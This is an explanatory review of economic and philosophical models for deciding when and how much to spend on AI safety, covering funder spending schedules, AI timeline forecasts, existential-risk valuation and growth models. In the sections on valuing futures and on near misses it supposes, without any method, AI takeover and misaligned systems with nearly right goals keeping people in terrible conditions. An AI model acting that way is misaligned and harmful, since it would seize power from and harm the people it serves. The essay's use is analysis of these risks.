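| 10 | 88% | 56% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 12% | 44% |

In the first row, 20 units are nearly enough. Another 20 would raise the chance of a safe transition by only 12 points if AI arrived late, while having none would lower it by 76 points if AI arrived early. In the last row, 20 units achieve little at either date, but 40 give an 88% chance at the later date, so the funder should accept being unprepared in year 5 to be ready in year 25.

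Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve can't produce the last row, because the first units of work are always the most valuable.

Cook and Corlouer found bets of both kinds in their full model. In one case, the median arrival date is 2030, but the chance of success if AI arrived immediately is only 0.1%. The discount rate is low, and influence matters little because research can largely replace it. The best schedule saves money now, even though AI will probably arrive within eight years. Cook and Corlouer think that such cases are uncommon, and that a funder who can't move past the flat bottom of the curve this century should spend more steadily.

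With a 2050 median and medium difficulty, the funder should instead spend fast now, mostly because it needs influence, which is rapidly becoming more expensive.

Other people's research also raises the probability of a safe transition, but the model leaves it out. Cook and Corlouer call this probably the model's biggest weakness, especially for anyone who expects AI to arrive late, and suggest adding a term for outside research to the equation for R. In the two-date example, suppose that other people will supply 20 units of research by year 25 but none by year 5. If an even chance of success takes 30 units, both plans now give 50%, so waiting no longer has an advantage. If it takes 20, spending now gives 74% and waiting gives 51%. The example supports Cotton-Barratt's argument for preparing for early arrival without assuming a logarithmic curve.

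### Forecasts and funding since 2022

The forecasts in the nine cases are now four years old. A 2030 median was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote and is about four years away now, so a funder with that median has less time today than even their fastest schedules allowed for.

Current forecasts also cover a wider range. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) were much more conservative in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.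 If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The definitions explain part of the gap. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But there is some reason to move the panel's dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it even more.

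Even the panel's dates would reverse one of Cotton-Barratt's results. Interpolating between them puts about 41% of the probability before 2100 in the next 20 years and nearly all the rest in the following 50, so the ratio of the probability of early arrival to that of late arrival is about 0.7 instead of 0.22. If we keep the other medians from 2015, work aimed at early arrival is about ten times as valuable in the first model and twice as valuable in the second. Those medians are probably out of date too, particularly the one for the amount of work done so far.

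The $4 billion starting budget is also out of date. Cook and Corlouer got it by assuming that about 15% of the wealth committed to effective altruism would go to AI risk. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the next month.

Yearly giving has nevertheless grown a lot. The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. More than half of the 2026 figure comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which by Cook and Corlouer's count spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021.

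We can't tell from this whether funders are now spending fast enough, because the model's recommendations are shares of capital. Spending $1.85 billion a year is 5% of capital if the total is $37 billion, but 35% if it is $5.3 billion. The bulletin also lists more than a dozen funders. Each has to consider how the others will respond, which a model with a single funder can't represent.

### What the objective leaves out

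Cook and Corlouer let the user decide whether "success" means avoiding an existential catastrophe, aligning AI with human values, or preventing AI from causing enormous suffering. Each definition has its own success function. Someone who only requires humanity to survive might consider the problem easy, and someone who also requires AI to share human values might consider it hard. This can change the spending schedule by a lot, in a direction that depends on the forecast. If both expect AI around 2040, the person who considers the problem easy should spend 18% a year and the person who considers it hard should spend 8%. If both expect it around 2030, the figures are 25% and 35%.

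Cook and Corlouer's 10% is the chance of success in worlds where safety work can make a difference, which excludes worlds where AI would go well or badly whatever anyone did. A funder who thinks many worlds are hopeless therefore shouldn't enter a lower probability for that reason.

The objective also gives no value to money that isn't spent on AI safety. Cook and Corlouer accept this limitation and say that their model best suits a funder who has already divided its budget among causes. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* dropped the same assumption out of concern that it trivialised the question. That model values leftover money, and its best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year for a 2050 median. This is below all of Cook and Corlouer's rates for the same median, though the two models also differ in other ways. The omission matters less to someone who thinks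 a safe transition is worth vastly more than anything else the money could buy.

Under this objective, near misses count as complete failures. In the two-date example, suppose an even chance of full success takes 30 units of research, while an even chance of a partly good outcome takes 10. If the partly good outcome is worth nothing, waiting is better, with a 44% chance of full success against 12% for spending now. If it is worth half as much as full success, the two plans tie. If it is worth 60% as much, spending now is better, with an expected value of 0.58 against 0.51. Partial credit favours early spending here because it makes the first units of research more valuable. Cook and Corlouer suggest maximising some function of the success probability as a simple way to allow for intermediate outcomes, but the funder would still have to decide how much a partly good outcome is worth.

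## Valuing what comes after AI arrives

A funder who wants to say how much a partly good outcome is worth has to put values on whole futures instead of sorting them into safe and failed. The objective is then the expected value of what follows AI's arrival, and the date weight includes the gap Vs − Vf between the value of success and the value of failure. If the gap is the same at every date, the funder should follow the same schedule as Ana, who cares only about the probability of a safe transition. The schedules can differ if the gap changes with the arrival date, if spending affects the gap, or if research can produce outcomes between success and ordinary failure.

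### Bostrom's argument about delay

The best-known reason to think the gap is nearly flat comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. The argument is about settling space, and it has five premises:

1. An advanced civilisation could support a huge population. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. With 10 billion people around each, it would hold 10²³ people at a time, or about 10³⁸ if computers could run human minds.
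2. Those lives would be worth living.
3. A life counts for the same however many other people exist and whenever it is lived. Bostrom allows some departure from both conditions.
4. Each second of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses the potential for more than 10¹³ lives.
5. Galaxies last for billions of years, but our actions can shift the date of settlement only by years or decades.

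The first four premises seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible, but the fifth reverses that conclusion. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years with a constant population. A ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of that future, while raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point gains one part in a hundred. A percentage point is therefore worth at least ten million years of delay, which is the figure Bostrom gives. Population size cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether the supercluster could hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸.

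On these assumptions, the gap shrinks by about a billionth for each year that AI arrives later, which is far too little to affect a schedule. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk. The EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase for the cost of failing to settle space, and suggests calling that cost "astronomical stakes" instead. The stakes are the size of the gap, but the schedule depends only on the waste from delay, which is how much the gap shrinks per year of delay.

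The argument doesn't work for someone who counts only people alive today, since those people can't wait ten million years. Even a discount rate of 0.1% a year reduces the value of a percentage point to about ten years of delay.

### If the risk continues

Bostrom's exchange rate also needs a civilisation that survives for about a billion years after the transition. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out what existential risk reduction is worth if humanity goes on facing high risks. The simplest model, which Thorstad takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is

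v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is 999.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival secures this century's value and the chance of more, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore

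fr × v/r = fv.

Removing all of this century's risk gains one century's value, however high the risk was, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future that survival would secure. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point gains 0.01v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. At 20% risk per century, this is a twentieth of a century's value, or five years of human existence instead of ten million.

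Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If the risk is 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v in the simple model. It is worth 0.5v if the value of a century grows linearly, 4.5v if that value grows with the square of time, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as it might during steady expansion through space. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of v.

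The assumption that helps most is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe,

where V_safe is the value of a future at the lower level of risk. The first term can't exceed v. The second can be very large, but it shrinks quickly as N grows, because later dangers would probably destroy what the action saved. With r at 20% and f at 10%, Thorstad gets these values, in centuries:

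| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, growing wealth or space settlement would reduce risk fast enough. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single body able to manage the risks. But scheduling models assume something like this whenever they treat the transition as a single event that settles the future. If a safe transition this century reduced later risk to 0.1%, N would be 1 and the same action would be worth 20 centuries.

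*Duration of the time of perils* quotes a 2022 comment in which the researcher Carl Shulman lists ways this could happen. Aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI, local production could make recovery from disasters easier, and advanced technology could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman argued that if civilisation has better than even odds of reaching such a state, its life expectancy is very long.

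Much lower odds would be enough for someone who maximises expected value. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the perils end this century and risk then falls to 0.01% per century, and that otherwise the 20% risk per century continues forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 2.1 centuries, 21 times as much as in the simple model. Thorstad has conceded that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils restores astronomical value, but he presents the argument as one of several that could each reduce the total by a few orders of magnitude.

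*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar reply without assuming that risk will fall. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, humanity's expected lifespan is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, and the lower rate contributes nearly all of it.

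This dispute affects how much to spend on safety much more than when to spend it, because the gap is constant if the risk after the transition is the same whenever the transition happens. The schedule would change if later risk depended on the arrival date, for instance because a world with twenty more years to prepare would be safer afterwards.

### How good are the futures we survive into?

A civilisation can last a long time and still go badly. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) splits the value of the long-term future into two factors. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The value scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a "best feasible future", which MacAskill and co-author Fin Moorhouse place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

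MacAskill illustrates the argument by setting Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%. Raising Surviving to 100% would then add 2% of the value of a best feasible future, while raising Flourishing to 100% would add 72%, or 36 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that Flourishing is low because near-best futures are a narrow target that future people probably won't aim for. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that even a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could be far better than anything humanity has known.

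If Flourishing is 10% no matter when AI arrives, it multiplies the value of success by 0.1 at every date, so the schedule for safety research doesn't change. The case against maximising the probability of survival rests on actions that affect both survival and Flourishing. *Against Maxipok*, published by Forethought, which also published MacAskill's series, gives an example. A strong world government could cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but authoritarian rule would make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. Someone who maximises the probability of survival should support the world government, but its expected value is 0.95, compared with 0.99 for the status quo.

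Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. Forethought argues that the rule depends on futures falling into two tight clusters, one near-best and one near-worthless. Futures might cluster this way if any society good enough to survive converges on the right values, if value has a low ceiling that most surviving societies would reach, or if the best use of resources is vastly better than every other use. But an immortal dictator might never come to care about what is valuable, and rival groups could divide up space and use their shares very differently. Anyone who is unsure which of these theories is true should also expect the value of futures to be spread between the extremes.

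A funder who can affect only the chance of a safe transition doesn't need such clusters, because the weight on each date depends only on the average value of the futures that follow success at that date.

However, the average has to be taken over the futures in which someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average Flourishing is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future they saved is worth only 1.9% on average. If this reduction were larger for early AI arrivals than for late ones, say because only a badly run world would rush, it would shift effort towards late arrivals.

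MacAskill sees tractability as the weakest part of the case for working on Flourishing. One company can pay for alignment research, whereas rules on space or the rights of AI systems may need international agreement. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* accepts that events this century could have permanent effects, but finds no evidence that we can predict whether those effects would be good or bad. For example, a space treaty signed now might be worse than one written later with the help of superintelligent AI.

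Cotton-Barratt questioned the distinction between survival and flourishing in an EA Forum *Discussion Thread* (2025), saying that reducing existential risk from AI almost entirely means improving futures in which "we" survive in a broad sense, even if all the humans die. A takeover by AI systems that build something of moderate value could count as a failure to survive or a failure to flourish, so a modeller has to choose one and set Q, Vs and Vf to match.

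Suppose AI arrives at date t with probability p(t), the transition is safe with probability Q, and F(t) is the level of Flourishing after a safe transition. If failure is worth nothing, the objective is the sum of p(t) × Q × F(t) over arrival dates. If AI arrives at t, an extra point of Q is worth F(t), so safety work should favour dates when a surviving world would be good. An extra point of F is worth Q, so work on Flourishing should favour dates when the world is likely to survive.

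### Value that depends on the arrival date

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives rough estimates of how the value of success varies by date. Mia Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how valuable the future would be without an AI takeover, for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. They did this by multiplying the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or compromise.

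| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four factors for 2045 in fact multiply to 0.16.)

Both sets of estimates are highest for AI arriving in 2035. If AI arrives early, it may improve so fast that a small group can seize power. If it arrives late, China is more likely to lead, and Taylor and MacAskill both think extreme concentration of power would be much more likely under Chinese dominance than under American dominance. They put little trust in the numbers and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

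Taylor's values are three to five times as high as MacAskill's, but the schedule depends only on the relative values of the dates, which are nearly the same in both sets of estimates. If the three dates were equally likely, 2035 would get about 44% of the total weight under either set.

Differences in what people can achieve can matter more than these weights. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if automation came in 2035 should focus on 2027 only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 points (on Taylor's estimates) or 1.5 points (on MacAskill's) if automation came then. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition, but that funders probably don't, because they would struggle to spend large sums usefully before 2027. For work on Flourishing, Forethought tentatively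 favours arrival dates more than ten years away, mainly because it thinks a takeover is less likely then.

A steady trend is easier to model. Suppose the value at stake grows by 1% for each year that AI arrives later, perhaps because institutions are slowly getting better prepared. With a 5% arrival hazard, a 9% return and no other discounting, the share of capital to spend each year under the spending formula falls from 3.3% to about 1.9%. Taylor's estimates don't fit any single growth rate, since they rise by about 3% a year until 2035 and then fall by more than 6% a year.

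### Outcomes worse than extinction

MacAskill's two-factor model assumes that surviving has positive expected value. Critiques such as *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* object that a surviving civilisation could spread wild animal suffering through space, ignore the interests of digital minds or punish wrongdoers excessively. Moorhouse replied that negative futures are neither negligible nor very unlikely, and that the "Better Futures" series left them out to keep its argument focused.

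How much bad futures matter depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness. Allowing for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. Suppose 90% of safe transitions lead to a future worth 1, and 10% lead to one with an equal amount of suffering. The average value of success is 0.5 if suffering counts four times as much, and −0.1 if it counts ten times as much. MacAskill still suspects that pursuing the best futures matters more than preventing the worst, partly because the worst are rarer and ways to prevent them are hard to find.

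If success were worth less than failure at every arrival date, the funder shouldn't try to raise Q at all. If success were worth less only when AI arrives early, those early dates would have negative weights, and the funder would want knowledge to arrive after them.

Failures can also be worse than extinction. If they are equally bad at every date, this doesn't change when research should be done. But research affects the likelihood of near misses, in which an AI system has almost the right goals. Such a system might keep people or digital minds alive in terrible conditions, while one with no interest in people might kill them. A limited amount of safety research could therefore turn an ordinary failure into something worse, even though more research would prevent both.

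In the earlier choice between buying 20 units of research now and waiting to have 40 in year 25, spending now was better when a partly good outcome was worth 60% as much as full success. Suppose that the intermediate outcome is instead a near miss worth −0.5, where extinction is 0 and full success is 1. If nothing else changes, the expected values are:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Spend now | −0.26 |
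| Wait | 0.38 |
| Never buy any research | −0.06 |

Twenty units of research leave a 76% chance of a near miss, so spending now is worse than doing nothing whenever a near miss is worth less than about −0.18. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how safety research affects the chance of near misses. A funder worried about near misses would have reason to favour research that makes failures less harmful, or to avoid starting a programme it can't finish.

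### Money left after AI arrives

The value of success can also depend on the funder's own savings. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens values the leftover capital M by its logarithm and extinction at 0, so the objective is

J = ∫ p(t) Q(R(t)) log M(t) dt.

Research raises Q, and saving raises log M. When AI arrives, an extra saved dollar is worth Q/M. The case for saving is therefore strongest when Q is already high, because more research would then add little and the funder will probably survive to use the money.

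Dickens solved the model in ten-year steps over two centuries. The funder should spend nothing on research in the first decade if AI is very unlikely to arrive by the end of it. Spending should rise as the median arrival date approaches, and fall again if that date passes without AI. If the median is 100 years away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Using the logarithm implies a judgement about how bad extinction is. Log M is zero when M is 1, so the model treats survival with one unit of money left as no better than extinction. The result therefore depends on the unit. Suppose a funder has $1 billion and a 50% chance of success. To raise that chance to 51%, it should be willing to give up about 13% of its money if M is measured in millions of dollars, or 33% if M is measured in single dollars.

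A more natural payoff is B + log M, where B is the value of humanity's survival apart from the funder's money. As B grows, the leftover money matters less, and the best schedule approaches one that maximises the probability of a safe transition. Bostrom's assumptions make B enormous. Even on Thorstad's simple model with 20% risk per century, the future is worth four centuries of human existence, far more than one foundation's endowment could add. A funder who cares about everyone should therefore give leftover money little weight when scheduling safety work, unless the money could itself greatly improve the world after AI. Dickens also raises the opposite possibility, that AI will change the economy so much that the money becomes useless.

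## Survival-weighted welfare in economic growth models

The funders in the earlier examples divide a fixed budget. Economists who study growth usually consider a whole society, which pays for safety by consuming less. Its objective is survival-weighted welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt − H(t)) u(c(t)) dt.

Here c(t) is consumption per person at date t, u(c) is the yearly well-being, or utility, that people get from it, and ρ is the yearly rate of pure time preference. λ is the hazard rate of catastrophe from any source, now including AI, and H(t) is the accumulated hazard, or the integral of λ from today until t. The factor e^(−H(t)) is the probability of surviving until t, and years after a catastrophe have zero value.

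### A discount rate that policy can change

Yaari (1965) used this kind of objective for a consumer who does not know how long they will live, and Cropper (1976) used it for a society whose pollution could cause a catastrophe.

If λ is constant, the weight on year t is e^(−(ρ+λ)t), so a hazard that nobody can affect adds to the discount rate, as background risk does. A society that can affect the hazard needs to know what a change is worth, because an extra percentage point of risk this year reduces the weight of every later year by 1%.

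Let V(t) be the expected value of the future from date t on, discounted back to t. An extra percentage point of risk at t lowers expected value by 1% of V(t), so V is the shadow value of survival. If a failed AI transition would kill everyone, V(t) is also the value at stake in the date weight. Unlike before, the cost of safety is forgone consumption, so each dollar spent on safety lowers welfare by u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption.

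### What a year of life is worth

In an ordinary saving problem, adding the same number to utility in every year doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan gains equally. When plans differ in how long people survive, the safer plans gain more, so the level of utility matters as well as its slope. Economists set the utility of being dead at zero and work out the level from what people will give up to reduce their risk of dying.

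The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (c u′(c)).

American estimates put the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. Annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6.

How v changes as people get richer depends on the curvature of utility, γ. Marginal utility is c^(−γ), so doubling consumption halves it if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. The utility function is

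u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

or ū + log c if γ is 1. The constant ū makes v equal 6 at today's consumption. The choice of γ then has large effects:

| Curvature γ | Value of a year of life if consumption doubles, in years of the new consumption | Most that extra consumption could ever add to today's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | No limit |
| 2 | 13 | 17% |
| 3 | 25.5 | 8% |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. Rich people then have little to gain from more consumption and a lot to lose by dying.

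### Why growing wealth pushes safety spending later

The earlier worked example can show how this changes the schedule. As before, a year's spending x adds x^η to the knowledge stock, each unit of research adds the same amount to the chance of a safe transition, and the arrival hazard is constant. But society now pays for research out of its consumption, which grows at rate G.

Spending at date t costs society something only if it is still alive and AI hasn't arrived, and the planner discounts that cost at ρ. The same factors reduce the benefit of research done at t, so they cancel. What remains is the falling marginal utility of consumption, which makes a dollar of safety spending cheaper by γG a year, and the growth rate g of the value at stake. Safety spending should therefore grow at the rate

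(γG + g) / (1 − η)

for as long as it is a small share of consumption. With 2% economic growth, η at 0.3 and g close to zero, that is 2.9% a year if γ is 1 and 5.7% if γ is 2.

In these models, a higher discount rate ρ makes a society spend less on safety at every date, because it has no fixed safety budget to use up. A foundation with a fixed budget would instead spend it faster.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the effect of wealth as a "pivot to safety" that is consistent with evidence such as the growth of health care. The effect is modest over short periods. Spending that grows 5.7% a year rises by only a third in five years, so the effect gives little reason to wait if AI is likely to arrive within that time. Gan's model, which limits risk instead of trading it against consumption, gives the opposite timing.

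### How long to run a risky AI

Jones uses this framework to study an AI that raises growth and might kill everyone. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate G of 10% a year and the extinction risk is λ. Society chooses the number of years, T. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk come at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is proportional to

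e^(−λT) u(c₀e^(GT)),

where c₀ is today's consumption. Another year of AI costs λu(c) in expected utility and gains Gcu′(c). Society should therefore stop when

v(c) = G/λ.

Population size and ρ multiply the cost and the benefit equally, so neither affects the answer. With a 1% yearly risk, G/λ is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption instead of six:

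| Curvature γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, G/λ is only 5, and society should not run the AI at all under any of these curvatures. The cutoff is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the table is mainly useful for showing how sensitive the answer is.

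The answer also depends on whether consumption would keep growing without AI. If it would grow by 2% a year after the AI stopped, people would get richer anyway, so extinction would destroy a better future. With this growth, a ρ of 2% and a 1% yearly risk, the best running time falls from 40 years to 30 if γ is 1, and from 4.5 years to zero if γ is 2. The discount rate also no longer cancels out, so lowering ρ to 1% reduces the best running time for a γ of 1 from 30 years to 20.

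### One-time risks and longer lives

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, growth is either 10% or infinite, the latter being an economic "singularity", and AI may also halve the death rate. The table gives the highest extinction risk that society should accept:

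| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Even infinite consumption adds little to welfare when utility has a ceiling. Longer lives add a lot because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as existential risk. Someone who might live for 200 years instead of 100 has a strong reason to accept that risk, even if they care little about getting richer. Bostrom's model of the launch date makes a similar trade-off in years of life.

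Jones notes that society might do better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The second model can be used to calculate the smallest reduction in risk that would justify waiting. Suppose the risk is 4% now and AI would raise growth to 10%. When γ is 1, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.66 percentage points. When γ is 2, the threshold is only 0.12 points, but it rises to 0.58 if AI would also halve the death rate. How long a planner is willing to wait for safety work can therefore depend as much on AI's medical benefits as on how much people value consumption.

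### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much a selfish society should spend to make it safer. The model has two periods. In the first, society divides its income between consumption and safety. Extinction may happen at the end of that period, and if it doesn't, people enjoy the rest of their lives.

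At the best level of spending, the last dollar's worth of consumption is worth as much as the risk reduction it could have bought. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending. For an average American, the value of remaining life is about 180 times yearly consumption. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

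The full model gives much larger numbers. In the baseline case, AI poses a 1% extinction risk after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With γ at 2, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

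| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Five years until the risk | 16.9% |
| Twenty years until the risk | 10.2% |

More effective spending can reduce how much society needs to spend. Moving the deadline from twenty years away to five raises yearly spending but lowers the total from about two years' GDP to about ten months' GDP. The model holds spending constant until the deadline, so it can't show which years should get the most spending.

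The large figures follow from the value of life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

Jones also drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the draws. It was zero in 33% of them, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, lowering the assumed risk to 0.1% is enough to make zero spending optimal.

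American GDP is about $29 trillion, so even 1% would be $290 billion a year. Manifund's bulletin forecasts that funders will give $1.85 billion in 2026, less than a hundredth of that, though this leaves out most of what AI companies spend themselves. The gap would remain even if the inputs changed a lot, but it depends on money being able to reduce the risk. Nobody has measured what a trillion dollars of safety spending would achieve, and a field this small could not absorb it quickly.

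### Why faster technology might make the future safer

If growth makes society willing to pay more for safety, faster growth could reduce risk in the long run. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops this argument in two steps.

In the first, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. The total hazard over all time is

∫ λ(A) × (time spent at each level of A) dA.

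Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology, so it lowers the cumulative hazard if this is finite. If the cumulative hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary speed-up doesn't change that. A permanent speed-up can make survival possible if it makes the total finite. Stopping progress would keep the hazard rate constant forever, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

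The second step adds a planner who can give up consumption for safety. In the main simulation, the hazard is proportional to A × z², where z is the share of potential consumption that society actually consumes. If technology doubles and society keeps its consumption the same, z halves and so does the hazard. On the best path, once society has started paying for safety,

c u′(c) = 2λV.

The left side is the gain from a proportional rise in consumption, and the right side is the loss from the added risk. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as society gets richer while V approaches a ceiling, so the hazard must fall. The hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, it falls too slowly, and if γ is below 1, it settles at a positive level.

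This produces an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the Kuznets curve in economics, which rises and then falls as countries develop. Poor societies accept new dangers, and rich ones pay to remove them. This result doesn't require the planner to care much about distant generations. In the simulation, ρ is 2%, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. Today's hazard is 0.1% a year and rises for about 25 more years before it falls. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%.

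Jumping ten years ahead along this path raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because society skips ten years of risk. A permanently higher level of technology has roughly the same effect on safety policy as a proportionally lower ρ, so being richer can partly make up for being less patient.

The result is weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, which describes an AI transition more naturally. If each step forward carries a fixed risk, as in Jones's first model, taking the steps faster leaves the total risk unchanged, and stopping is the safest choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration can still lower this kind of risk if society is already sacrificing consumption for safety, but they warn that their formula exaggerates how easily one safety measure can cover several dangerous projects at once. In a newer version,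 *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

This argument doesn't imply that AI companies should speed up, because it concerns technology as a whole and fails if safety can't keep pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve only with time, however fast technology advances. The hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the chance of surviving forever is about 14%, but it falls to zero if A grows in proportion to the 1.5th power. Safety could depend on time in this way if AI safety research takes years of serial work. The main model can't represent such research, because its safety spending takes effect at once and leaves no knowledge for later years.

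Critics have also questioned the link between wealth and safety. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treated consumption as the source of risk, when technology is more plausible. The 2024 model uses technology instead. In a 2019 EA Forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman argued that even rich countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. That objection still applies to the 2024 model, whose planner has no rivals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers total risk only if policy failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of growth. A long arms race could be such a failure.

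### Is there a limit to how good life can get?

When γ is 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the utility that unlimited consumption could provide. Someone who expects AI to make life many times better will reject that ceiling, and will therefore also reject much of the case for caution.

Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* gives an empirical reason to doubt that γ is as high as 2. Studies find that a 1% rise in income raises the value of a life by 0.5% to 1%. In Jones's framework, this implies a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8, whereas a γ of 2 would imply a rise of more than 2%. At a γ of 0.5, Jones's first model has no stopping point, even with a 2% yearly risk, because each extra year of AI eventually raises expected utility even as the chance that anyone survives to enjoy it shrinks towards zero.

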